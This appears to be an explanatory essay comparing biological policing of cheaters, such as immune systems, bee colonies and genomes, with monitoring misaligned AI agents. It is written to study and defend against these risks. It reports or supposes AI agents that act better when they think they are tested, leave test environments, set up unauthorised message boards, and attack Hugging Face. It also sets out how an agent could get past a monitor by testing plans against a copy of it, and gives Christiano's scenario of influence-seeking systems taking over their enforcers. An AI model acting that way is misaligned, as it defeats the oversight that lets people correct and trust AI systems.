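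T cells recognise mutant cells by the protein fragments that their MHC molecules display. A mutant cell has no means of displaying only healthy fragments, which is close to a physical constraint. It can stop displaying fragments, as the first Tasmanian devil cancer does, but that normally exposes it to natural killer cells. The immune system also recognises many microbes by parts they can hardly do without, such as a molecule in the cell walls of many bacteria, or the double-stranded RNA that most RNA viruses make when copying themselves.

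Egg scent is less well understood. If Ratnieks is right that queens mark their eggs with a chemical, a worker would have to produce something similar to save hers. This occasionally happens. In 1994 Benjamin Oldroyd and colleagues described an Australian honeybee colony in which workers produced many of the males even though the queen was healthy. Later tests found that other bees removed these workers' eggs more slowly than those of ordinary workers. The trait has remained rare.

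Young ant workers emerge with almost no colony smell, and older workers tolerate them until they acquire it. A queen of a slave-making species can exploit this tolerance to enter a nest, kill the resident queen and leave her own eggs for the workers to rear.

### How tumours get past the immune system

Tumours have more ways of evading enforcers than worker bees do. Bukkuri and Adler describe several.

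| What the tumour does | Effect on the enforcers |
|---|---|
| Displays fewer MHC molecules | T cells have fewer fragments to inspect |
| Makes PD-L1, a protein that healthy tissue uses to restrain immune attacks | T cells that reach the tumour hold back |
| Grows slowly and exposes T cells to the same fragments for a long time | The T cells become "exhausted" and lose much of their ability to kill |
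| Makes more of the "Win" form of a protein called Flower, which normally marks healthy cells | The tissue removes the tumour's healthy neighbours instead |
| Releases signals that change nearby immune cells | Some of these cells help the tumour grow new blood vessels |

A tumour finds ways to evade suppression by mutation and by reusing abilities already in the body's genes, and this blind search limits how far it can go. Suppose a particular mutation has a 1 in 10 million chance of arising at each division. In a tumour of a billion cells, each cell is about thirty divisions from the first, so about 3 in a million carry the mutation, or 3,000 cells. If an evasion needs two such mutations and neither helps without the other, the expected number of cells with both is 0.009, so the chance that the tumour contains even one is below 1 percent. Real tumours have better odds, because many mutate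 faster than this and because the first step often helps by itself. But an evasion that takes several steps, all useless until the last, is practically out of reach.

A planning agent can work out all the steps before taking the first, and discard plans that would fail. Suppose a monitor would catch 99 of every 100 harmful plans. An agent that tries one at random gets through 1 percent of the time. An agent that can predict the monitor's verdict, perhaps by running a copy of it, can check 100 plans and has a 63 percent chance of finding one that will pass. With 500 plans the chance is over 99 percent. When a tumour's attempt to evade the immune system fails, cells die and the T cells that recognised them multiply. The agent's failed attempts use only some computing time, and the monitor never sees them.

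People evade enforcement by reasoning too. Bukkuri and Adler note that when Ghana placed observers at some polling stations, fraud fell there and rose at neighbouring stations without them. When Romania put cameras in examination rooms, cheating fell overall, but richer students could still individually bribe the people in charge.

### Christiano's argument

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that this could defeat attempts to police AI.

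1. Machine learning tries out huge numbers of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well in training.
2. Some of them may be "influence-seeking", meaning that they tend to expand their own power. Once a system understands the world well enough, influence-seeking will also produce good scores, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence.
3. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem helpful does not remove the influence-seekers. It makes seeming helpful their best strategy.
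4. Suppressing them, with what Christiano calls "immune systems", therefore depends on some kind of epistemic advantage. The enforcer has to know or understand something that the influence-seeker does not.
5. Influence-seekers that can out-think the enforcer can avoid detection, and may even take over the enforcer to gain more influence.
6. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people cannot do the enforcing themselves, so the enforcers must be automated.
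7. If machine learning plays a large part in building those enforcers, they come under the same pressure towards influence-seeking as the systems they police.

Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. One reason to worry is that many different goals would make a system seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. The gradual pace of training is reassuring, because a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But Christiano expects later training to strengthen influence-seeking about as readily as it improves the system's grasp of the intended goal.

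He also suggests, as a partial remedy, not training a whole system end to end on its final results. If people understand the reasoning that goes into each part, they have more control over what emerges. But he thinks that once influence-seekers exist, a complicated economy of many interacting systems only gives them more openings. The influence-seekers would behave well until people could no longer recover from many systems failing together. If developers had promptly fixed every small failure, they might not have seen a medium-sized one to warn them by then.

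Since 2019, several developers have reported that their models can often tell tests from real use and that some behave better when they think they are being tested.

The fourth step is easier to satisfy than it sounds because an enforcer can have an epistemic advantage without being more intelligent. A T cell understands nothing about tumours, but it can detect a cue that they cannot easily control. Developers can similarly keep complete records of what an agent does, examine the activity inside its model, and know which of its tasks are tests. They may lose this advantage if the agent discovers or gains control of the cues they rely on.

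The seventh step depends on what the enforcer is for. Influence is of little use to a small program that only labels actions safe or unsafe and has no tools, memory or further tasks. But a monitor that simple may be unable to interpret what a capable agent is doing. The more a monitor has to interpret, the more it resembles the agents it watches, and I know of no general way around that trade-off.

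### Corrupt police

Biological enforcers can also break the rules themselves. In the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, the queen and egg-laying workers seem to do most of the policing. In 2011, Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán modeled such policing in what they called the corruption game. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) restates the model and then changes one assumption.

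Individuals meet in pairs. Each either cooperates or cheats, and each either punishes cheaters or leaves them alone, which gives four types. A "corrupt" enforcer cheats and punishes other cheaters. The table shows the payoff to the type on the left when it meets the type at the top.

| | Cooperator | Ordinary cheater | Honest enforcer | Corrupt enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | r | −s | r | −s |
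| Ordinary cheater | t | 0 | t − p | −p |
| Honest enforcer | r | −s − c | r | −s − c |
| Corrupt enforcer | t | −c | t − q | −q − c |

Here r is the reward for cooperating with a cooperator, t is the larger gain from cheating one, and s is the loss from cooperating with a cheater. An ordinary cheater loses p when punished, and a corrupt enforcer loses q. The punisher loses c by punishing either one.

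Corrupt enforcers and ordinary cheaters gain equally from cooperators. When they meet a corrupt enforcer, the ordinary cheater loses p, while the other corrupt enforcer loses q + c. Corruption can therefore hold ordinary cheating down if

p > q + c

which means that enforcers must get off more lightly than everyone else. Take r = 2, t = 4, s = 1 and c = 0.2, with punishments of p = 5 and q = 3. The population can settle at about 52 percent cooperators and 48 percent corrupt enforcers, each with an average payoff of 0.57. If everyone cheated without punishment, each would get 0, and if everyone cooperated, each would get 2. Corrupt policing is better than none, but it wastes most of what cooperation could produce. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded that punishment for enforcers should always be lighter than for others.

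Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin found a better outcome when cooperators make a very small payment to enforcers. Honest enforcers can then resist every other type if p and q are both larger than t − r, which is 2 here. Everyone cooperates and gets a payoff of 2. With these punishments, the corrupt and honest outcomes are both stable, so which one a population reaches depends on its history. In simulations that began with nearly everyone corrupt, up to 80 percent of runs ended in honest policing, and the chance was highest when enforcers and ordinary cheaters faced about the same punishment. Honest policing can still decay, because once it has removed the cheaters, cooperators who do not pay the enforcers can spread by chance, and without the payments corruption can return.

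Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues (2018) reached a compatible result in *Hypocrisy and Corruption*. When power was very unequal, a selfish and powerful minority kept everyone else cooperative, and when it was more equal, the group as a whole did the punishing. Applied to AI, these models suggest that developers should audit monitors as strictly as the agents they watch, especially monitors with wide privileges. But the models assume that a corrupt enforcer's cheating is visible to the others it meets, which would not be true of a monitor that misbehaves only when unobserved.

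Neither model includes bribery. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* describes a model in which cheaters can bribe a central authority. That model helps explain why societies limit how severely the authority can punish and keep other checks such as juries and lawsuits. A developer who relied on a single central monitor would have no such checks if an agent won it over.

### AI farmers that police each other

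*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests whether AI agents could keep one another aligned if people no longer controlled them. The paper simulates an economy of 100 farms, each run by an AI agent. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm needs a partner with the other crop to make beer. Every agent follows a "constitution" of up to ten short written principles.

1. The agent chooses between two kinds of seed, which may yield different amounts.
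2. The program pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each agent learns what the other's constitution promises and decides whether to trade.
3. Agents that have made beer choose how much to send to humans and invest the rest in expansion.
4. Each agent revises its constitution in light of the round. For a quarter of the farms, on average, the language model first replaces one principle with a new one.
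5. Forty farms close and forty new ones replace them. The more beer a farm invested, the more likely it is to win a new farm, which inherits its constitution.

Beer given to humans cannot be used for expansion, so selection works against generosity. Chassang compared four starting constitutions, each in ten simulations of 100 rounds, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. All four promised humans at least half of the beer, though the last allowed a 30 percent share after a trade with a partner that made no promise to humans.

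| Starting constitution | Trading rule | Share of beer sent to humans | Units sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Trade with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | Refuse partners who do not promise humans at least 40 percent | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | Also refuse partners who are not selective in the same way | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | Apply both rules if humans received over 40 percent in the last round, otherwise require only that partners send something | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

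Enforcement delayed the loss of alignment but did not prevent it. With the first three constitutions, the share of beer sent to humans had fallen to about 6 percent by the last twenty rounds. The pragmatic rule did better throughout, but its share kept falling too. Agents seldom dropped their promises outright. Instead, they weakened them, added conditions, or replaced them with notes about seeds. Many were still refusing trades at the end, after much of the generosity that policing was meant to protect had gone. Norm enforcers sent humans hardly more beer than simple enforcers did, because they refused so many trades that the farms made less of it.

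The mathematics explains why strict enforcement is fragile. Let u be the share of farms that are selfish, and let enforcers send humans a share s of their beer and trade only with each other. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability u and invests all its beer. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − u and invests the fraction 1 − s. Selfish farms therefore grow faster when

u > (1 − s)(1 − u), or u > (1 − s)/(2 − s)

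If enforcers give away half their beer, they need a two-thirds majority just to keep pace with selfish farms. They can defeat a few selfish newcomers, but repeated mutations will eventually push the selfish share past one third, and getting back below it is much harder. In Chassang's simplified model with 30 farms and very rare mutations, enforcers' long-run share of the population is about 1 in 500 million.

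Pragmatic enforcers avoid this trap by behaving selfishly when they are in a minority, so selfish farms never outgrow them. In theory, if mutations between these two types are equally likely in either direction, a population with only these types consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. The simulation fell short of this because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it.

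Chassang points out that punishing cheaters can spread in human groups because it helps a group outcompete others, but sending beer to humans does nothing for the farms. A group of farms that enforces the rule of sending beer grows more slowly than a selfish group, so selection between groups, which preserves enforcement in nature, would work against enforcement here.

The simulation is far from a forecast, because Chassang set the rates of closure and rewriting high to speed up evolution and left out any human who could intervene. The policing also requires many independent producers that can see each other's constitutions, and a company that published an agent's constitution would still have to show that the agent followed it. Smaller models gave broadly similar results.

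### What people can do for the enforcers

Outside such a simulation, people can give enforcers some advantages that immune systems lack. They can test a monitor on cases with known answers. If the monitor misses 1 harmful action in 100, a test with 300 harmful actions has a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one miss. The developer can then retrain or replace the monitor and test again. The test works only if the monitor cannot tell planted cases from real ones.

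Developers can also vary the monitors that police an agent. Suppose ten monitors each catch 99 percent of harmful plans, and their mistakes are independent. An agent that has a copy of one monitor can find a plan that always gets past it. If the developer picks one of the ten at random to check each action, that plan passes only about 11 percent of the time. The benefit is smaller if the monitors share a base model or training data.

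Chassang suggests that developers keep some of their most capable models for monitoring and intervention, so that agents in general use could not adapt to them. Doctors similarly hold some antibiotics in reserve, which limits bacteria's chances to evolve resistance. Reserving models would mean holding back products that customers want. Chassang also warns against weak defences, comparing them to low doses of antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. An agent that repeatedly meets a weak safeguard without being stopped can learn to get around it and pass the method on.

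Enforcers can also have institutions behind them. *Sanctions as honest signals* notes that some individuals punish others to dominate them or out of spite, and that many human societies have set up institutions to handle punishment instead. Monitors could report to people who have the authority to stop an agent and no stake in its success. Chassang would also train ordinary agents to recognise misbehaviour in others, preserve the evidence and report it, since a central monitor cannot see everything.

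Christiano's argument is weakest where the enforcer does not need to understand the agent. The grid in Ratnieks and Visscher's experiment kept the queen away from the comb because she was too big to fit through it, whatever she was trying to do. An agent without access to a company's payment system cannot make payments, however clever it is. Developers can also choose cues that are hard to fake. An agent can easily lie about its intentions, but the network traffic from copying its weights is hard to hide.

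Weaker monitors can also help when an agent has room to act. In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research had GPT-4 act as an attacker and hide flaws in programs it wrote. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, picked out the most suspicious programs for a limited amount of expert checking, which caught more of the flaws than checking at random. Both models are now long out of date, and the result does not show how much more capable than its monitor an agent can be before the monitoring fails.

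Limits on access fail if the agent finds a flaw in them, as the July agents did when they left their test environment. Such limits also make agents less useful. An agent that manages a company's servers needs the power to change them, so for that work its developer must still rely partly on a monitor's judgement.

### Proposals for an AI immune system

Computer scientists have copied the immune system before. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded the short sequences of requests that programs normally make to an operating system, and treated unfamiliar sequences as foreign. The method detected several kinds of real attack. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto defeated a later system based on this method by working out which sequences it accepted, then adding harmless requests to an attack until every sequence looked normal.

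Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose a defence with six layers for AI agents:

- **Hardware identity.** Secure chips prove which agent is running and that nobody has altered its software.
- **Barriers.** Isolation and access limits block some operations before the agent reasons about them.
- **Fixed rules.** Quick checks look for known attacks.
- **Vaccines.** The system responds to a new attack with a new rule or a small change to the model's internal workings.
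- **Checks between agents.** The system audits messages and chains of trust.
- **Shared immunity.** Agents send each other vaccines that carry a signature proving their origin.

Before an agent uses a vaccine, a simulator tests it on harmless behaviour and rejects it if it blocks too much of that behaviour. Shen and colleagues describe their design as a conceptual framework that they have not yet tested in large-scale experiments.

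The design mainly addresses outsiders who hijack a well-behaved agent, for instance by planting false entries in its memory. It is less suited to an agent that is misaligned from the start, because much of the defence sits inside the agent's own reasoning. Self-destruction in cells has the same weakness, since about half of human cancers carry a faulty version of p53, a gene that helps trigger it. The hardware and barrier layers would hold up better, because they do not depend on the agent's cooperation. Sharing vaccines could protect many agents quickly, but an attacker who forged or stole a signature could spread a malicious vaccine by the same route.

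*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) draws on the body's fast, general defences. Its first layer searches incoming text for phrases typical of attempts to hijack an agent, and rejects data in the wrong format. If the system detects an attack, it adds checks and works more slowly until the threat has passed, much as inflamed tissue recruits more immune cells.

The comparison with microbes holds for the format check, since an attacker has to send data the system will accept. It is weaker for the phrases, which an attacker can reword. Extra checks after an alarm help only if something triggers the alarm, which a careful agent would try to avoid. A convincing test of either design would therefore let the attackers study the defence first, as Wagner and Soto did.

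## How good is biology's own record, and what did it cost?

The immune system that these designs copy keeps most people free of life-threatening cancer for decades, and cells, insect colonies and genomes have each evolved enforcers too. Hopes for policing misaligned AI agents rest largely on successes like these. But the enforcers also fail often, and the successes required large sacrifices.

### How often the enforcers fail

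*Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), from the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), estimates that about one person in five develops cancer, and that one man in nine and one woman in 13 dies of it. In 2024 doctors diagnosed 20.6 million new cases, and about 9.8 million people died of cancer, roughly one death in six worldwide. IARC expects 34.4 million new cases a year by 2050.

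The record looks far better when counted per cell. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, so one cancer among five people is one per 150 trillion cells, and the body replaces many of those cells repeatedly over a lifetime. A company might similarly report that nearly all of its agents' actions were harmless. But one tumour can kill a patient even if her other cells are healthy, so the rate that matters to her is the rate per person.

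Aktipis and colleagues found reports of cancer-like growths in six of the seven lineages that evolved complex bodies. In the seventh, the green algae, they found none in large seaweeds such as sea lettuce, only *Volvox* mutants with body cells that turn into reproductive cells. *Volvox* is a simpler relative of those seaweeds. In the Philippines, 39 percent of the massive corals of one genus had smooth white tumours, which destroy a coral's normal structure and lower its fertility. Mutants of one mould grow as a fluffy, shapeless mass that overruns neighbouring colonies. Growths that spread to distant parts of the body occur almost only in animals. Nobody has reported tumours in sponges or comb jellies, but few people have looked.

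Estimates of how common cancer is in other animals vary widely. An older survey of more than 9,000 post-mortem examinations found it in 2.8 percent of mammals, 2.2 percent of reptiles and 1.9 percent of birds. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (2023) used 16,049 examinations of 292 species and found tumours, including harmless ones, in 63 percent of ferrets and fewer than 0.4 percent of black-footed penguins. *The duality of microchimerism and cancer in parous women* (2025) gives that study's average for mammals as about 15 percent, or 10 percent for malignant tumours alone. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025) warns that some species have so few examinations that a different sample might have reversed some reported trends.

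Genomes seem to have an even worse record. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) presented the first human sequence without gaps. Transposable elements make up about 46 percent of it (1.41 billion of 3.05 billion DNA letters), while the instructions for proteins take up only one or two percent. *Telomere-to-telomere co-mapping of transposable elements and human genes* (2026) puts the share of transposable elements at more than half. The difference may come from what was counted, since the 2022 total is 54 percent when it includes other kinds of repetitive DNA.

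The 46 percent comes from past invasions and is a poor measure of how much cheating goes on now, since only about a hundred copies of the main active family can still move by themselves. Some of the remains now help control nearby genes, but each wave of transposable elements left thousands of copies or more before the defences caught up or the element decayed.

Some defences against cancer are remarkably good. Aktipis and colleagues cite more than 380 post-mortems of laboratory naked mole rats that found no malignant tumours, and fifty years of research on blind mole rats without a spontaneous one. Vets have since reported a few cancers in naked mole rats at zoos. Naked mole rats are protected by an unusual form of a molecule in the scaffold between cells, and by cells that stop dividing early when they touch. In blind mole rats, overgrowing cells release a signal that kills them and their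 neighbours.

### Lineages that left no descendants

Biologists can examine only lineages that survived or left remains. Suppose 1,000 lineages faced cheaters. Policing that worked in 90 percent of them would leave 900 survivors, while policing that worked in 1 percent would leave 10. In either case, a biologist who studied ten living lineages would find working enforcers in all of them. Because of this survivorship bias, the good policing in living bodies and beehives is weak evidence of how often policing succeeds.

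Nobody knows how often biology has failed to suppress cheaters, so we can't say how good its record is. Biologists count at least 25 separate origins of multicellular life, and only seven or so led to complex bodies. Cheaters may have kept some of the others simple, but a small, simple body can also be a good way to live. Lineages that died out soon after their cells began to cooperate probably left no trace.

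*Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) discusses "evolutionary suicide", the evolution of traits that benefit individuals but drive their species to extinction. It gives self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as possible examples. If a cheater drove its species extinct quickly, most of the evidence would be lost too.

Biologists can study some of the missing failures. Models and simulations include the groups that collapse, which is one reason to give weight to Ågren and colleagues' finding that enforcement evolved in every model they built. Biologists can also deliberately weaken the controls. When food runs out, cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* gather into a group, and some die to form a stalk that lifts the others. *Multicellularity in animals* (2022) describes experiments that forced selection to act within these groups. Lineages that contributed less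 to the stalk then spread, although selection among groups normally removes them. Such experiments show how groups can fail, but not how many lineages failed in the past.

### How bodies learned to police

Better defences against cancer spread because animals without them died. Nunney (2012) argues in *The real war on cancer* that selection favours stronger suppression whenever more animals die of cancer before they breed. A lineage that evolves larger or longer-lived bodies has more cells and more cell divisions, so more of its young die of cancer until extra protection spreads. Nunney therefore expects the risk of cancer before breeding to be about the same in small and large species. Individuals within a species have much the same defences, so larger ones should have more cancer, and tall people do have more cancer than short people.

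*Resolving Peto's paradox* (2020) estimates how much extra protection large bodies need. In its model, a lineage that evolves human size and lifespan needs enough new safeguards that a cell must acquire about 4 more disabling mutations to cause liver cancer, and 12 more to cause bowel cancer. For a blue whale, the figures are 6 and 18. This version of the model assumes that large animals get no help from their slower metabolism.

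In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how many deaths it takes to spread one improvement. Suppose a share p of a population of N animals has a gene variant that protects against cancer. The rest, q = 1 − p, have an extra chance s of dying before they breed. In each generation, about Nsq animals die for lack of the variant, and its share rises by about spq. Dividing the first by the second gives N/p deaths for each unit of increase in p. Adding these up from a starting share p₀ gives

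deaths = N × ln(1/p₀)

If one animal in a million has the variant at first, the logarithm is 13.8, so about 14 times as many animals die as are alive at any one time. The size of the advantage, s, cancels out, so a weaker advantage only spreads the deaths over more generations. This simple version assumes each animal has one copy of the gene. Haldane allowed for two copies and put the typical total at about 30 times the population. Other biologists think he overestimated it, because many of the animals that died would have lost out to competitors for food anyway.

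If animals without the variant have an extra 1 percent chance of dying young, the variant takes about 2,800 generations to spread through a million animals, or 70,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. A variant that starts in a single animal has only about a 2 percent chance of surviving the first generations, so about 49 in 50 such variants vanish.

Selection can work much faster when cheaters do more damage. *Wolbachia* bacteria live inside the cells of many insects and pass from mother to offspring. Sons can't pass them on, and some strains kill sons as eggs. Ågren and colleagues report that in the great eggfly butterfly, this can leave males at only a few percent of a population. A gene that keeps the sons alive can then spread within a few generations, but the butterflies acquired this defence only after most of their sons had died.

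This way of learning also prepares organisms only for past conditions. *A phylogenetic review of cancer resistance highlights evolutionary solutions to Peto's Paradox* (2022) gives the example of light-skinned people whose ancestors moved to the tropics. They have high rates of skin cancer because their skin evolved under weaker sun.

A human society cannot learn about AI agents in this way, because that would take many separate societies, most of which could fail without harming the others, and enough time for the survivors to replace them. Countries are not that separate, since they share the internet and many AI models. Even if they were, the lesson would come too late for the people in the societies that failed.

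### Learning without the deaths

Engineers can learn from failure with less harm than evolution can. They can crash a simulated service a million times, paying only for the computing, then work out why it failed and install the fix everywhere the same day. They can also prepare for attacks nobody has made yet. Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied near misses as well as crashes.

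This reply is strong, but it assumes that most failures are small. Suppose engineers need to see a kind of fault 20 times before they understand it well enough to fix it. If each occurrence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a catastrophe, they have a 98 percent chance of seeing all 20 without one. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, that falls to 12 percent. With fifty kinds of fault to learn about, the chance of getting through them all without a catastrophe is 37 percent, even at 1 in 1,000 per occurrence.

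It also assumes that small failures come first and that somebody acts on them. OpenAI's models had been improvising unauthorised message boards for weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, but that warning did not prevent it. The kind of agent Christiano fears, one that behaves well until it can do serious damage, would give no such warning.

Simulations are also limited to the possibilities their designers built in. A simulation based on OpenAI's original plan for its hacking exercises would have left out the cooperation that made the July attack possible.

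Lessons from past failures also stay useful only if the problem changes slowly. Mice and humans both use versions of the p53 protein because their cells still go wrong in much the same way as their common ancestor's did. Developers replace their AI models within months, though, and a safeguard that worked on one model may not work on the next. Tests can keep up only if developers repeat them for each new model and have time to act on the results before release.

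### What enforcement costs

Some of the protein fragments that T cells inspect look much the same in healthy cells as in dangerous ones. The body destroys many of the T cells that react strongly to its own fragments before they mature, but some survive and attack healthy tissue. In type 1 diabetes they kill the cells that make insulin, and in multiple sclerosis they damage the insulation around nerves. In 2023 Nathalie Conrad and colleagues examined the health records of 22 million people in the UK and estimated that about one in ten had at least one of 19 common autoimmune diseases.

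Some cancer drugs show the harm that stricter enforcement can do, because they block signals that restrain T cells. In one large trial for advanced melanoma, more than half of the patients who took two such drugs together had severe side effects, compared with about a fifth of those who took only one of them, nivolumab. Many of these side effects were immune attacks on organs such as the gut and liver. The combination also kept more patients alive, so doctors may still think it is worth the risk, but few healthy people would accept that risk to prevent a cancer they might never get.

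Suppressing tumours also slows repair and growth. To heal a wound, cells have to multiply, move and attract new blood vessels, and *Evolutionary foundations for cancer biology* (2013) points out that tumours use the same abilities. A body that restricted these abilities more tightly might have fewer cancers but heal more slowly. *Relationships between stem cell exhaustion, tumour suppression and ageing* (2007) describes how apoptosis and senescence, by removing damaged stem cells, also wear down the body's capacity to renew its tissues.

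Experiments with mice suggest that activating p53 only when needed can reduce this harm. Mice whose p53 is always overactive get fewer cancers but die younger, according to *Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer* (2021). "Super-p53" mice have an extra copy of the gene under its normal controls, so it acts only when needed. They also get fewer cancers but live as long as ordinary mice. Mice that also had an extra copy of a second tumour-suppressing gene lived longer than usual.

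Suppression has harmful side effects in genomes as well. When a cell silences a transposable element by packing its DNA tightly, the packing can spread to a useful gene nearby and switch that off too.

A monitor's false alarms are the closest thing in AI to autoimmune disease. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 99 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones will stop about 10,000 harmless actions a day, or a thousand for each harmful one. Even if it wrongly blocked only 1 in 10,000, it would still stop ten harmless actions for each harmful one. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to approve everything, and a business may turn the monitor off. The developer could run a check that uses little compute on every action and a more demanding one only when the first finds something, much as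 super-p53 mice activate their extra protection only in damaged cells, but this works only for harm that the first check can detect.

### How much cheating to tolerate

Because enforcement has drawbacks, bodies often keep cheaters in check without removing them all. Reviews of autopsies have found small prostate cancers in more than half of men who died of other causes after age 79. Thomas, Donnadieu and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Is adaptive therapy natural?* that such containment may be an evolved strategy, not just a failure to remove the cancer. They point out that cancer cells transplanted into mice with healthy immune systems can stay dormant for hundreds of days, but start growing at once in mice with weakened immune systems.

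Thomas and colleagues base the idea on a treatment called adaptive therapy. A strong drug kills the cancer cells it works on and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. If resistance uses up resources, a doctor can do better by stopping the drug early, letting the vulnerable cells recover and crowd out the resistant ones, and then restarting it. A clinical trial in men with advanced prostate cancer found that this delayed the disease. Thomas and colleagues hypothesize that a restrained immune system does something similar, but small tumours might instead persist because T cells fail to detect them.

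Mild cheating also persists in genomes. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) found in models that the more a selfish gene harms the individual, the more likely other genes are to suppress it, and the faster suppression spreads. A rough calculation, simpler than theirs, shows why mild cheaters survive. Suppose a selfish gene is present in a share p of individuals and lowers the fitness of each by h. A suppressor lowers its carrier's fitness by c whether or not the selfish gene is there. On average it helps only if ph is greater than c, so it stops spreading once p falls to c/h. With c = 0.001, suppression can hold a gene that lowers fitness by 0.1 down to about 1 percent of the population, but a gene that lowers fitness by 0.002 can stay in half of it. If the gene lowers fitness by less than 0.001, the suppressor does not spread at all.

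Natural selection acts against a harm only if it reduces the number of surviving descendants enough to matter, so the harms that persist are a poor guide to what people should accept. Cancer mostly kills people after they have had their children, so selection against it is weaker, though not absent. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (2025) notes that parents and grandparents still help their families, and that 5.9 percent of American women and 3.5 percent of men develop cancer before they are 50. Humans are a successful species even though cancer kills nearly ten million of them a year, but nobody would call an AI system safe just because humanity could survive a similar death toll.

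The usual reason for restraint in cancer treatment does not apply well to AI agents either. The cancer cells that a drug can kill take up space and nutrients that resistant cells would otherwise use. A misaligned agent that a monitor can catch does not hold back one that the monitor can't catch, unless both need the same scarce processors. The July agents shared their discoveries instead of competing.

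Tolerating some cheating can still make economic sense. Payment card companies lose roughly 7 cents to fraud in every 100 dollars customers spend, and they accept this because stricter checks would turn away too many honest customers. They can accept these losses because each theft is small, they can refund the victim, and one thief's success does not make every other card unsafe.

Some AI agents would meet the same conditions. Suppose an agent that handles refunds misbehaves in one task in a million and can give away at most 1,000 dollars each time. The average loss is a tenth of a cent per task, so a monitor at a cent per task would cost more than it saved. But suppose an agent that helps run a power grid misbehaves just as rarely and can cause 10 billion dollars of damage. The average loss is then 10,000 dollars per task, and almost any monitor that works is worth buying. If the damage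 were permanent, or too large for the society to recover from, the average would understate the harm, because there would be no later tasks over which to spread the loss.

An acceptable rate also has to hold when many agents fail together, which can happen when they share the same faulty weights. A company's 1,000 refund agents might lose nothing for years and then all give away money on the same day. The company would need to cap their total daily payouts as well as each agent's.

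The people who bear the losses should also have a say in how much misbehavior is tolerated. A hospital might accept that one agent in a thousand exaggerates how much paperwork it has finished, since a clerk can correct the record. If the same proportion chose dangerous drug doses, patients would be harmed, and the hospital would need a pharmacist to check each dose before a nurse gave it.
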